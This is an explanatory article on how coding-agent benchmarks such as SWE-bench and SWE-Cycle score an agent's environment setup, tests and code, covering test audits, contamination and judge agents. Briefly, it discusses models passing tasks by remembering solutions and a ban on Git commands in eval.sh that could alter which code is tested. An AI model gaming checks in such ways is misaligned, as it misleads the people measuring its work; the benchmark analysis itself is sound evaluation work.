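# Scoring coding agents on environment, tests and code instead of pass or fail

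## What a pass/fail score records and what a rubric adds

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software largely by itself, reading files, running commands, editing code, checking the output and deciding what to do next. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. Most benchmarks mark each agent run (one attempt by an agent at one task, with everything it changed and produced) as a pass or a fail. The headline figure is the solve rate, the share of runs that meet every requirement. Some newer benchmarks mark parts of the work separately and give partial credit. The fullest example is the benchmark in *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which gives separate marks for the software environment an agent sets up, the tests it writes and the code it changes.

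The tasks come from ordinary software maintenance. A repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. An issue is a written report of a bug or a request for a new feature. To resolve an issue, a developer writes a patch, which lists the exact lines to add and remove, and submits it to the project as a pull request. If the maintainers accept the pull request, they merge it into the repository. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. In one benchmark task, a user of the mathematics library SymPy had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers' test calls `kernS` on that input and checks that it returns the right expression.

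### The SWE-bench rule

The usual pass/fail rule goes back to *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), who gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after each fix and threw out tasks that would not install or had no test that went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

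Each pull request splits into two pieces. The changes to the program itself form the reference patch, and the changes to the test files supply the reference tests. The agent sees neither. It receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and it has to edit the code. Grading then runs as follows:

1. A script restores the repository to its state before the fix, applies the agent's patch and adds the reference tests.
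2. It runs the tests on the FAIL_TO_PASS list. These failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has solved the problem in the issue.
3. It runs the tests on the PASS_TO_PASS list. These passed both before and after the developers' fix, so they check whether the agent has broken something that used to work.
4. If every test on both lists passes, the task counts as resolved. If one test fails, it does not.

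A fixed program that runs the reference tests and returns pass or fail is called a script grader. Every SWE-bench task has at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test, and 40% have two or more. A median of 51 further tests per task check whether existing behaviour still works. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Flaws in the benchmark partly explain that low figure, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) showed. OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague issues and unfair tests, and three people labelled each task. The screening removed 68.3% of them, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys other successors, which cover more programming languages, issues that contain images, and longer tasks, as in SWE-Bench Pro. According to Guan and colleagues,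 all the SWE-bench variants still supply a ready-made environment and grade against a fixed set of reference tests.

### What the verdict leaves out

Before a project's code can run, someone has to set up its environment by installing the right version of the programming language and of every package the project depends on. This can take a lot of work in an unfamiliar project. Jimenez and colleagues did it by hand for each release of each project, using the projects' documentation. The agent therefore starts with a working environment, and its score doesn't measure whether it could have set one up itself.

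A pass/fail score also doesn't count the tests the agent writes. This is a little odd, since SWE-bench includes a pull request only if its developer followed the good practice of changing the tests along with the code.

The rule also treats all failures alike. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that partial fixes, patches that break other features and attempts that yield no valid patch all count equally as unsuccessful. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) illustrates this with a patch that repairs seven of ten target tests, a share of 0.70, but leaves the task unresolved. In a real case, on one task in *IDE-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each passed 91.7% of the tests in all five attempts and scored zero. The core function worked, and output formatting or an edge case probably caused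 the failures.

A strict pass/fail rule can be justified because a program that fails one test may be useless to the person who needs that feature, and because the rule leaves no room for argument about how much a fault matters. The share of tests passed is not an obvious replacement. A SWE-bench task has 9.1 FAIL_TO_PASS tests on average and as many as 1,633, and the tests may not represent equal shares of the work. Forty tests may check one easy requirement while a single test checks the hard one. Sensible partial marks require a description of what "partly right" means for each part of the task.

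A pass can hide faults too. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports the results of running the developers' other tests as well. One agent's patch for the web framework Django passed the official check but failed an existing test elsewhere, because the new encoding function no longer matched the old decoding function.

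### OpenAI's audits of the tests

All of this assumes that the reference tests are fair, and OpenAI has twice found that many are not. The first audit, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These were the tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team re-checked any fault they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

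- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow: they demanded a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide: they checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had faults of other kinds.

A task from the code checker Pylint shows the narrow kind. The developers' fix introduced a function named `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name but the issue does not mention. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the import breaks before any check runs. Jimenez and colleagues had meant to exclude tasks whose tests call newly created functions, but this one got through both their filter and OpenAI's 2024 screening. A SymPy task shows the wide kind. It describes only one of the three issues that the original pull request fixed, but its tests check all three.

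The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. That 16% is a lower bound, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Guan and colleagues cite the result as if nearly 60% of SWE-bench Verified's tests were flawed, but the audit does not support that, because OpenAI had selected the tasks most likely to have faults. Even the lower bound is well above the earlier estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, where Brand and Denain (2025) checked 40 unsolved tasks by hand and put the share of invalid tasks at 5% to 10%.

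OpenAI found a second problem, contamination, in which a model has been trained on the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of Django. Such a pass is evidence of memory more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

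OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when it published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to each task's repository investigated the task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five software engineers examined each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

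There were four kinds of fault: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, descriptions that mislead, and tests that check too little. The two reviews differed most on the last kind. The engineers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

Tests that check too little raise scores, whereas the other faults mostly lower them. The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, either because weak tests let incomplete work through or because the model guessed or remembered what the tests required. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks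 in either audit, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

A leaderboard can still be useful for comparing agents when some of its tests are faulty. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied 35 published runs on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, and looked for tests that depend on a name or file path that the task neither states nor allows the agent to infer. Units of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without one. When Ding removed the affected tests, the ranking of the agents held up. This suggests that such tests distort scores more than rankings, though Ding also found that they favour agents that reproduce the original project's names.

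### The tasks in SWE-Cycle

Guan and colleagues, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese technology company Meituan, pooled 1,531 existing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and applied three filters.

The first filter, for contamination, removed the 128 tasks that a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, patched successfully without seeing the issue. The second, for triviality, kept only tasks whose original pull request had drawn at least one review comment and taken at least a day to resolve, which cut the pool from 1,403 tasks to 523. The third was for unreliable tests. Guan and colleagues re-ran the reference tests on the code before and after the developers' fix, and dropped 34 tasks whose results did not follow the expected pattern.

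The remaining 489 tasks cover nine programming languages. Python accounts for 68.9% of the tasks and Go for 18.0%, while C, Ruby, JavaScript, Rust, TypeScript, Java and PHP make up the rest. Of the 489, 225 come from Verified, 203 from Pro and 61 from Multilingual.

Two of the filters are weaker than they look. The contamination filter removed 128 tasks, 124 of them from Pro and only one from Verified, but OpenAI, which probed other models with hints about each task, found contamination rarer and milder in Pro than in Verified. The filter tests only what a single model recalls without hints, which probably misses much of what models remember. The test filter catches tests that no longer run properly, but it cannot catch narrow ones. Pylint's narrow `get_annotation` test gets through because it fails before the fix and passes after it, as the filter requires. SWE-Cycle therefore relies on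 its scoring method to treat unusual but correct solutions fairly.

Each task comes in four versions. Three are isolated tasks, each of which tests one stage of the work and supplies the others ready-made. The fourth is the full run, which Guan and colleagues call FullCycle.

| Version | What the agent receives | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Environment (isolated) | The source code, on a machine with only an operating system and the language installed | A working environment with every dependency in place |
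| Code (isolated) | The issue, and the repository in a working environment | A patch that resolves the issue |
| Tests (isolated) | The issue, and the repository with the fix already in it | Tests that target the issue |
| Full run | The issue and the bare repository | All three, in one session |

The isolated code task is close to SWE-bench. An agent has 90 minutes for an isolated task and three hours for a full run. Full runs are needed because errors carry over from one stage to the next. An agent that installs the wrong package in the first stage has to work with it in the next two, and a benchmark that supplies each stage ready-made doesn't measure this effect.

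### What a rubric adds

SWE-Cycle replaces the single pass/fail verdict with a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each mark. The rubric scores a full run on three dimensions: environment, tests and code. Each dimension receives a static score and a dynamic score, both of 0, 1 or 2, so a dimension is worth up to 4 points and a full run up to 12. The static score comes from reading the files without running them, and the dynamic score comes from what happens when the work runs. Either score can be higher than the other, because tidy code may crash and a patch that passes its tests may mishandle a case that none of them covers.

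The middle mark of 1 makes partial credit possible. In one isolated code task, from the spreadsheet library PHPSpreadsheet, the agent fixed the immediate error by adding a missing method but left out related changes for references between worksheets. The script grader gave it 0, the same as for an empty patch, while the rubric gave it a quarter of the marks.

A script cannot apply a criterion such as "the direction is right but the fix is incomplete", so scoring it takes a judge, which is a language model, or an agent built on one, that assigns the scores. SWE-Cycle uses SWE-Judge, an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.5. It works in the same container (a sealed-off software environment) that the coding agent being scored used, reads the reference patch, and can run commands and write its own tests. A judge can be wrong, so its scores can be trusted only as far as the judge agrees with competent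 people.

A full run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how the two kinds of marking differ. The task was to add an optional version number to the configuration of Flipt, a Go server that lets developers switch software features on and off. The agent set up the environment, added the version field and its validation code, updated the configuration schema, and wrote tests. SWE-Judge compared the patch with the developers' own, confirmed that the project compiled, and ran the agent's tests with and without the fix.

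| Dimension | Static | Dynamic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 2/2 | 2/2 | 4/4 |
| Tests | 2/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Code | 2/2 | 2/2 | 4/4 |
| Whole run | 6/6 | 5/6 | 11/12 |

The run earned 11 of 12 points, or 0.917. It does not count towards SWE-Cycle's solve rate, which includes only runs with full marks. It would very probably have counted as a success under SWE-bench's rule, which applies to the code alone, because the code earned full marks and passed all the target tests. The two all-or-nothing rules therefore give opposite results for the same work, and neither result shows that the environment and the code were sound and that the only weakness was in the tests.

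The agent lost a point for how those tests fail. With the fix removed, they should fail in a way that points to the missing behaviour, but they did not compile because they refer to `cfg.Version`, a field that does not exist in the old code. The deduction is debatable, since any Go test that names a new field directly will fail to compile without it. But the agent could probably have avoided the problem with a test that loads a configuration file with an invalid version number and expects an error. That test would compile with or without the fix.

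## Scoring environment setup

To set up an environment, an agent turns a folder of source code into a program that runs. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into recurring stages. The agent installs system packages, such as compilers and shared libraries, and the language runtime, which executes the project's code. It then installs the project's dependencies, the outside packages its code imports. Compiled languages also need a build, which translates the source code into a form the machine can run. Finally, the agent sets up the test runner, which finds and runs the project's tests. A project in several languages may need a separate runtime and set of dependencies for each.

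Mistakes often surface long after the agent makes them. Li and colleagues trace an attempt to set up DataHub, which combines Java services, Python tools and a web frontend that runs on Node.js. The agent installed Node.js 17 without error. Seven commands later the frontend failed its check, because version 17 comes with an encryption library that no longer supports a hashing method the frontend needs. Installation messages confirm only that a package installed, not that its version suits the project, so a grader has to try the project out instead of relying on them.

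Most benchmarks supply the environment because a broken one makes every patch fail, good or bad. The benchmark's makers build one environment per task, confirm that it works and give it to every agent. This is laborious, and *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) mentions writing scripts for each task, configuring builds and inspecting the results by hand. It also describes a setup that relied on packages already installed on one machine and failed on another. Documentation is often little help. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation, deployment and release a significant issue.

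### SWE-Cycle's scale

In SWE-Cycle, the agent leaves a configured container and a script, `setup.sh`, that should repeat the installation. SWE-Judge bases the static score on the script and the configuration files. The scale for the dynamic score differs between the isolated task and the full run.

| Mark | Static score | Dynamic score, isolated task | Dynamic score, full run |
|---|---|---|---|
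| 0 | Core dependencies absent, or `setup.sh` missing or fundamentally broken | The environment does not activate, or every test fails | The environment does not activate, or the language tools are missing |
| 1 | Core dependencies present, but with obvious gaps: a missing package, a risky version or a script that would not reproduce the setup | The environment activates, but some tests fail | The environment activates, but import, build or test collection fails |
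| 2 | All necessary dependencies present, a clear and repeatable script, no version conflicts | All FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass, and no PASS_TO_PASS test newly fails | Activation, import or build, and test collection all succeed |

In a full run, the dynamic score comes from three checks in order. Activation shows whether the environment starts and the language tools respond. The import or build check shows whether the project's main packages load or compile. In test collection, the test runner loads the test files and lists the tests without running them. In a full run on the forum software NodeBB, SWE-Judge found Node.js in place, imported the packages and collected 359 tests, and the environment scored 4 out of 4. In a run on Open Library, Python started, but a core package failed to import because a module named `web` was missing. The agent had also used a different environment tool from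 the one it was told to use, and the environment scored 2 out of 4.

Guan and colleagues describe the same three checks as the dynamic evaluation for the isolated task, but the scale they publish for that task requires tests to pass. The full-run scale only requires the test runner to collect them. If a project's tests need a running database, the test runner can usually still list them without it, so an environment that lacks the database can get a dynamic score of 2 in a full run but would get 1 or 0 on the isolated scale. Environment scores from the two settings are therefore not directly comparable.

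The isolated scale also has an unstated requirement that the grader add the developers' fix to the code before running the FAIL_TO_PASS tests. These tests fail by definition without the fix, so even a perfect environment could not otherwise get full marks.

### Imports, builds and passing tests

EnvBench covers 994 Python, Java and Kotlin repositories that a simple fixed script could not set up. The agent submits a shell script, which the grader runs in a fresh container. For Python, the grader then uses pyright, a tool that analyses code without running it, to count the imports for which it finds no installed package. For Java and Kotlin, it tries to compile the project. The setup succeeds only if the script finishes without an error and the check finds no problems.

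These checks are cheap enough for a large benchmark, but they miss problems that appear only when the program runs. They also reject some good environments. Two of the benchmark's creators, both with professional Python experience, wrote setup scripts for 30 randomly chosen Python repositories, and only 66.7% passed. Some of the code imported obsolete Python 2 modules, and some chose its imports while running, which pyright cannot follow. The practical ceiling on the Python tasks may therefore be nearer two thirds than 100%. The best agent of early 2025, which used GPT-4o, was far below it: it set up 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the others. (*EnvAgent* (2026) uses the name EnvBench for an unrelated benchmark of 54 repositories, in which a program runs a list of checks inside each finished container.)

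*RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces RATBench, which gives partial credit. It has more than 2,500 repositories in Python, Java, Rust, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. For Python, the score is the share of a repository's verified tests that pass in the agent's environment. If a repository has no tests, the grader looks for a way to start the program or generates "smoke tests", which check only that basic parts of it run.

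These substitute tests may be too easy. Huang and colleagues' agent, RAT, scored 50.5% on repositories that came with tests and a working container recipe, and 92.0% on repositories with neither. They suggest that RAT can work out what to run without existing configuration. Easier tests seem at least as likely an explanation. The tests are not trivial for every agent, though, since an older one, Repo2Run, scored only 3.0% on the repositories with neither.

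For the other languages, RATBench checks only that a standard build command finishes. For JavaScript that command can be `npm install`, which does little more than download packages. RAT's scores of 98.7% for Rust and 63.2% for Python therefore measure different things, and the gap is weak evidence of which language is easier to set up.

### Why the number of tests must be fixed

The share of tests that pass also depends on how many tests are counted. A test runner can list only the tests whose files it can load, so a missing package may remove tests from the list instead of making them fail. If the grader uses that list as the total, an environment with a missing package can score higher than a more complete one.

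Suppose a project has 100 tests, and 60 of them need a database library. Method A installs everything, and 80 tests pass. Method B leaves out the library, so the test runner finds only 40 tests, of which 38 pass.

| | Tests collected | Tests passed | Share of collected tests | Share of all 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Method B | 40 | 38 | 95% | 38% |

EnvBench's secondary measure, the average number of errors per repository, has a similar problem because it covers only repositories where the agent's script finished. On Java and Kotlin projects that use the build tool Maven, the agent with the lowest average, 21.4 errors across 65 repositories, had set up only 9 of the 665 Java and Kotlin repositories. Another agent had set up 196 of the 665 but averaged 26.8 errors across 216 Maven repositories. Eliseeva and colleagues state beside each average how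 many repositories it covers.

Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, solve this by fixing the total in advance. They took 200 Python repositories from RATBench and EnvBench and had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, try three times to build an environment that collects as many tests as possible. They accepted an environment only if it met three conditions:

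- Collection finishes without errors twice in a row.
- Both collections list exactly the same tests.
- Every file in the repository is unchanged, so that the agent cannot add or delete tests.

The largest accepted collection gives the reference count D for that repository. If P tests pass in the environment under evaluation, its score is

score = min(P, D) / D

and the benchmark reports the average over all repositories. The minimum keeps the score from exceeding 100% when a method finds more tests than the reference agent did.

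The reference count includes every test that loads, even one that would fail in a perfect environment because of a bug in the project, so a score of 100% may be impossible. For Python repositories without a container recipe, RATBench avoids this by excluding tests that fail in a manually verified environment, which takes more work. The bias in the reference count matters less when comparing methods, since the total is the same for all of them.

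SWE-Cycle's isolated scale has a fixed set of tests, because the FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS lists exist before the agent starts. The full-run scale doesn't specify how many tests to expect, so it may not reveal that tests were skipped. Some Python test files skip themselves when an optional package is missing, and collection still succeeds without those tests.

Pan and colleagues also measured the gap between collection and passing tests. With their own agent, Graph2Env, collection succeeded for 81.0% of the repositories, but the average score for passing tests was 59.3%. Claude Code, on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 71.5% for collection and 50.3% for passing tests. Among the tests that failed in Graph2Env's successfully built environments, 55.6% stopped with an error that usually means a service, such as a database server, is not running, and another 21.9% with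 one that typically points to a missing setting. SWE-Cycle's full-run scale would miss most of these faults.

A setup that works once may not work again. Pan and colleagues rebuilt each environment from its Dockerfile, the instructions for building a container, and 22 of Claude Code's 200 attempts failed during the rebuild. Claude Code had stopped once test collection worked in the container it was modifying, without checking that the Dockerfile would reproduce that container. SWE-Judge works in the coding agent's own container, and neither of its dynamic scales requires a rebuild. Reproducibility counts only towards the static score, which is based on reading `setup.sh`.

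### Working environments that the script grader failed

Running tests gives stronger evidence than reading files, but the program that runs the tests can break. Guan and colleagues found 3,267 disagreements between SWE-Judge and the script graders, and attributed 1,072 (32.8%) to a breakdown in the script's evaluation process. Human reviewers examined 105 disagreements from the environment task and agreed with SWE-Judge on all of them.

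On several tasks from Apache Lucene, a Java search library, the agent installed the right version of Java, the build tool Gradle and all the dependencies. SWE-Judge checked the test reports and found that all 108 tests had passed. The script grader gave a zero because it was written for Maven's output format and could not parse Gradle's message, `BUILD SUCCESSFUL`.

In a task from Google's Gson library, the script ran the tests through the Maven Daemon, a version of Maven that keeps a process running in the background to save time. The problem was a timeout while the daemon was starting, not the output format. All 10 tests passed under ordinary Maven, so SWE-Judge gave the environment full marks.

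The evidence from Node.js projects is weaker. In about 178 cases, a file that records the state of the installed packages was missing or corrupt after `yarn install`, and every later command failed. Guan and colleagues blame the test infrastructure, and SWE-Judge gave credit based on the submitted files, whether or not the tests had run. But a missing state file could also mean that the installation had failed, in which case the script's score of zero was correct. On the isolated scale, an environment in which no test can run should earn at most the two static points. The script's results were not useful in these cases, but that isn't evidence that the environments worked.

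The Lucene and Gson failures have simple remedies: a parser that reads Gradle's output, and ordinary Maven in place of the daemon. They are an argument for better scripts as much as for a language model as judge. Partial credit doesn't require a judge either, as Ding, Zhan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *FDE-Bench*. Its 136 tasks ask an agent to deploy an application, which means getting its services running, connected and monitored. The grader rebuilds the submission from scratch and applies four groups of automatic checks:

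score = 0.25 × (b + br + bre + brc)

The letters b, r, e and c stand for build, readiness, behaviour and conformance to the specification. Each is 1 if every check in its group passes and 0 otherwise. If the services build but never become ready, the score is 0.25. If they build, become ready and meet the specification but give wrong answers, the score is 0.75. Ding and colleagues accept a task only if a reference solution gets full marks and three trivial submissions, such as the unchanged starting files, fail to get full marks.

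A fixed program can repeat these checks under the same rules, but someone has to write a precise specification for every task. Ding and colleagues wrote their applications from scratch, whereas SWE-Cycle takes its tasks from existing projects with many different build tools. A judge is more useful for SWE-Cycle's tasks, provided it runs the project's tests, as it did for Lucene and Gson. A benchmark can also score how the agent works. EnConda-Bench, as described in *DeployBench* (2026), plants realistic errors in a project's instructions and evaluates the agent's planning, diagnosis and repairs as well as the final environment.

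### Results on the isolated task

Guan and colleagues tested six models that were current in spring 2026. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column covers only SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

| Model | Static score | Dynamic score | Average score | Solve rate | Solve rate, Pro tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 78.1 | 66.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.7 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 73.0 | 55.2 |
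| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 74.4 | 81.1 | 71.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 82.6 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 43.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 81.1 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 61.3 | 55.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.1 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 |

Every model solved setup more often than the other two isolated tasks. All but MiniMax-M2.7 have a higher static score than dynamic score, so the files tend to look better than the environment performs. Solve rates vary much more by the source of the task than among the three leading models, whose overall rates are within about six points of one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 95.1% of the tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, 85.3% of those from Verified and 66.0% of those from Pro. Guan and colleagues attribute the high Multilingual scores to smaller repositories with simpler dependencies. On the Pro tasks, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 are within a point of one another, and the margin of error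 is about seven points, so their order means little.

Newer models still fail many setup tasks. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues reported that seven models resolved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks in FDE-Bench. Gemini 3.6 Flash came first and Claude Sonnet 5 second with 72.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a subset of 25 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 resolved 72% alone and 92% when a practising engineer directed it.

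The program around the model also makes a large difference. HerAgent, from November 2026, groups the setup commands into blocks, checks each block before moving on, and returns to the last good state after a failure. In comparisons using the same model, it raised the success rate from 52.0% to 85.0% on Installamatic-Bench and from 46.3% to 70.4% on the repository tasks in SetupBench. Installamatic-Bench is lenient, since according to Eliseeva and colleagues it requires only one passing test. SetupBench runs a command chosen for each project and checks for the message "Setup successful". Guan and colleagues ran all six models on SWE-Cycle in OpenCode, a general-purpose agent program, so the models might well score higher with a program designed for setup.

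## Scoring the tests an agent writes

A good test for a bug fix fails on the faulty code because of the bug, passes on the fixed code, and covers the main cases the fix has to handle. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where a message can have a text field called `extra_tags`. When that field held an empty string, saving and reloading the message changed it to `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The agent's test creates a message with an empty `extra_tags`, saves and reloads it, and checks that the field still holds an empty string. The test fails on the faulty code because the field holds `None`, which is the reported bug. A more thorough set of tests would also check that the field is still `None` after reloading a message with no tags, because a careless fix might turn every missing value into an empty string.

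### The fail-to-pass rule

A script can check roughly whether a test fails before the fix and passes after it. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) uses this check in a benchmark that reverses the roles in SWE-bench. The agent receives the issue and the faulty code and writes tests, and the benchmark grades them using the developers' fix. A task counts as a success if at least one test goes from failing to passing and no test fails after the fix. The benchmark keeps 1,983 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks and drops the rest, mostly because the developers' own tests did not pass reliably on the fixed code.

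They also measured change coverage, the share of the fix's changed lines that the new tests run. This measures whether the tests reach the right code, but not whether they check its behavior. Agents' tests also helped filter fixes. When SWE-agent, an early coding agent, kept only the fixes that made its own failing tests pass, the share of correct fixes more than doubled. By July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported success on 70.3% of the tasks in a manually checked subset of SWT-Bench.

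SWT-Bench covers only Python. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI-SWT-BENCH*, applied the same rule to 1,963 tasks in eight languages. They tested 12 combinations of agent program and model on 340 of those tasks. The table shows the results of the best combination for each program, as percentages of tasks.

| Program and model | A test fails on the faulty code | A test fails, then passes | Success | Success, Python | Success, C++ |
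|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1 | 79.4 | 65.3 | 82.5 | 52.5 |
| MOpenHands, Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.3 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 67.5 | 42.5 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1 | 69.1 | 56.5 | 67.5 | 45.0 |
| MSWE-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.6 | 46.8 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 25.0 |

Writing a test that fails before the fix is easier than writing one that also passes afterwards. Claude Opus 5 wrote a failing test on 89.1% of the tasks, but on about a tenth of the tasks none of the failing tests passed after the fix. On another 14%, one test behaved correctly but a different test failed after the fix. The subset has only 40 or 45 tasks per language, so a single C++ figure has a margin of error of about 15 points. The advantage for Python is more reliable, because all 12 combinations did better on Python than on the eight languages together.

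Some of the failures were small slips. In a task from the search tool ripgrep, the agent expected line numbers in the output but never switched on the option that prints them, so its test failed on both versions. In a task from the web framework Express, the agent wrote a working test and then rewrote it to satisfy the project's style checker. The rewritten test no longer exercised the behaviour the fix had added.

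The failure of a task from Catch2, a testing framework for C++, is harder to blame on the agent's tests. The agent wrote four tests that all failed before the fix and passed after it. But Catch2 has an older test that compares the output of the whole test suite with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the older test failed and the task counted as a failure. A maintainer would want the saved copy updated, but would probably still consider the four tests good work.

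### SWE-Cycle's two-phase check

In SWE-Cycle's isolated test task, unlike in SWT-Bench, the agent can read the fix before writing tests. It leaves the tests and a script, `eval.sh`, that runs them. SWE-Judge then carries out a two-phase check:

1. It removes the fix and runs the tests, which should fail.
2. It restores the fix and runs the tests again, which should now pass.

The dynamic score depends on these two phases and on why the tests fail in the first phase. The static score depends largely on the assertions, which are the lines in a test that state what must be true, and on how many of the relevant cases they cover.

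| Mark | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `eval.sh` is missing or contains Git commands, the assertions are all meaningless (such as `assert True`), or the tests have nothing to do with the bug | The tests pass without the fix, or `eval.sh` does not run |
| 1 | The direction is right, but the assertions are imprecise, there is only one scenario, the overlap with the reference tests is low, or the tests merely mirror the patch | The tests fail without the fix, but for an imprecise cause (an import error, a setup failure, an assertion that is always false), or they still fail with the fix |
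| 2 | Meaningful assertions target the core of the bug and cover the main scenarios, with good overlap with the reference tests and some understanding beyond the patch, such as edge cases | The tests fail without the fix in a way that points to the bug, and pass with it |

The ban on Git commands probably exists because a script could use them to change which version of the code it tests. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition, also checks that an agent's tests fail on the old code.

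Tests of very different value can get the same single dynamic mark. A sound test that stops on an import error when the fix is absent gets 1, and so does a test that fails with or without the fix and would therefore reject every fix, including correct ones. SWT-Bench's rule would accept the first test and reject the second.

In a full run, SWE-Judge removes and restores the agent's own fix, so passing the second phase shows only that the tests are consistent with the agent's code. If the agent has misunderstood the issue, its code and tests may both be wrong in the same way.

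### Bad tests that a script accepts

Guan and colleagues give three examples of tests that undeservedly earned full marks from the script grader. In one, from a task in Ansible, a tool for automating computer set-up, the tests begin by importing `set_multipart_encoding`, a function that the fix introduced. With the fix removed, the import fails before any test runs. The script checks only that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it, so it accepted them.

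Developers' own tests often have the same property. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an example from the Python library attrs, where the reference tests import `to_bool`, a function that the fix adds. Without the fix, the test runner crashes while loading the file. With the fix, all 21 tests pass. In compiled languages, such tests do not build without the fix. This happened with the Go tests in the Flipt run, and *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) reports the same for Java.

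In the first phase, the import error stops the Ansible test before its assertions run, so the check gives no information about them. The assertions may still be good, and Guan and colleagues go too far in concluding that the test can't distinguish good code from bad. To find out whether it can, a grader would need a version of the code in which the function exists but behaves wrongly.

The second example comes from Vuls, a security scanner. The bug was in `config/os.go`, but the agent edited an existing test to call `convertToModel()`, a function the fix leaves unchanged. The test therefore passes with or without the fix. A correctly implemented fail-to-pass check would have rejected it in the first phase, so the fault is in one script, not in the rule.

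The third example is from a Rust version of coreutils, the basic Unix command-line tools. The issue concerned file names that are not valid UTF-8 text. The agent tested these names only in CRC mode, which computes a simple checksum, while the reference tests also cover SHA256 mode. A later change could break SHA256 mode without failing the agent's test. The fail-to-pass rule can't detect this kind of gap because a single test is enough to satisfy it.

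SWE-Judge gave both the Vuls and the coreutils tests 0.25, or one point out of four. Neither score fits the published scale well. The Vuls test is unrelated to the bug and passes without the fix, so it should have earned nothing. The coreutils test covers a single scenario, which is worth one static point. If it failed and then passed, as the script recorded, it should also have earned at least one dynamic point.

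It is uncertain how often agents write tests that satisfy the rule but miss the bug. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 fail-to-pass tests written by a language model, all of which targeted the core issue. The tests that missed it came from Pynguin, an older tool that generates tests without reading the issue. The manual check didn't assess whether the tests covered all the main cases, which the coreutils test fails to do.

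### Fault injection and mutation testing

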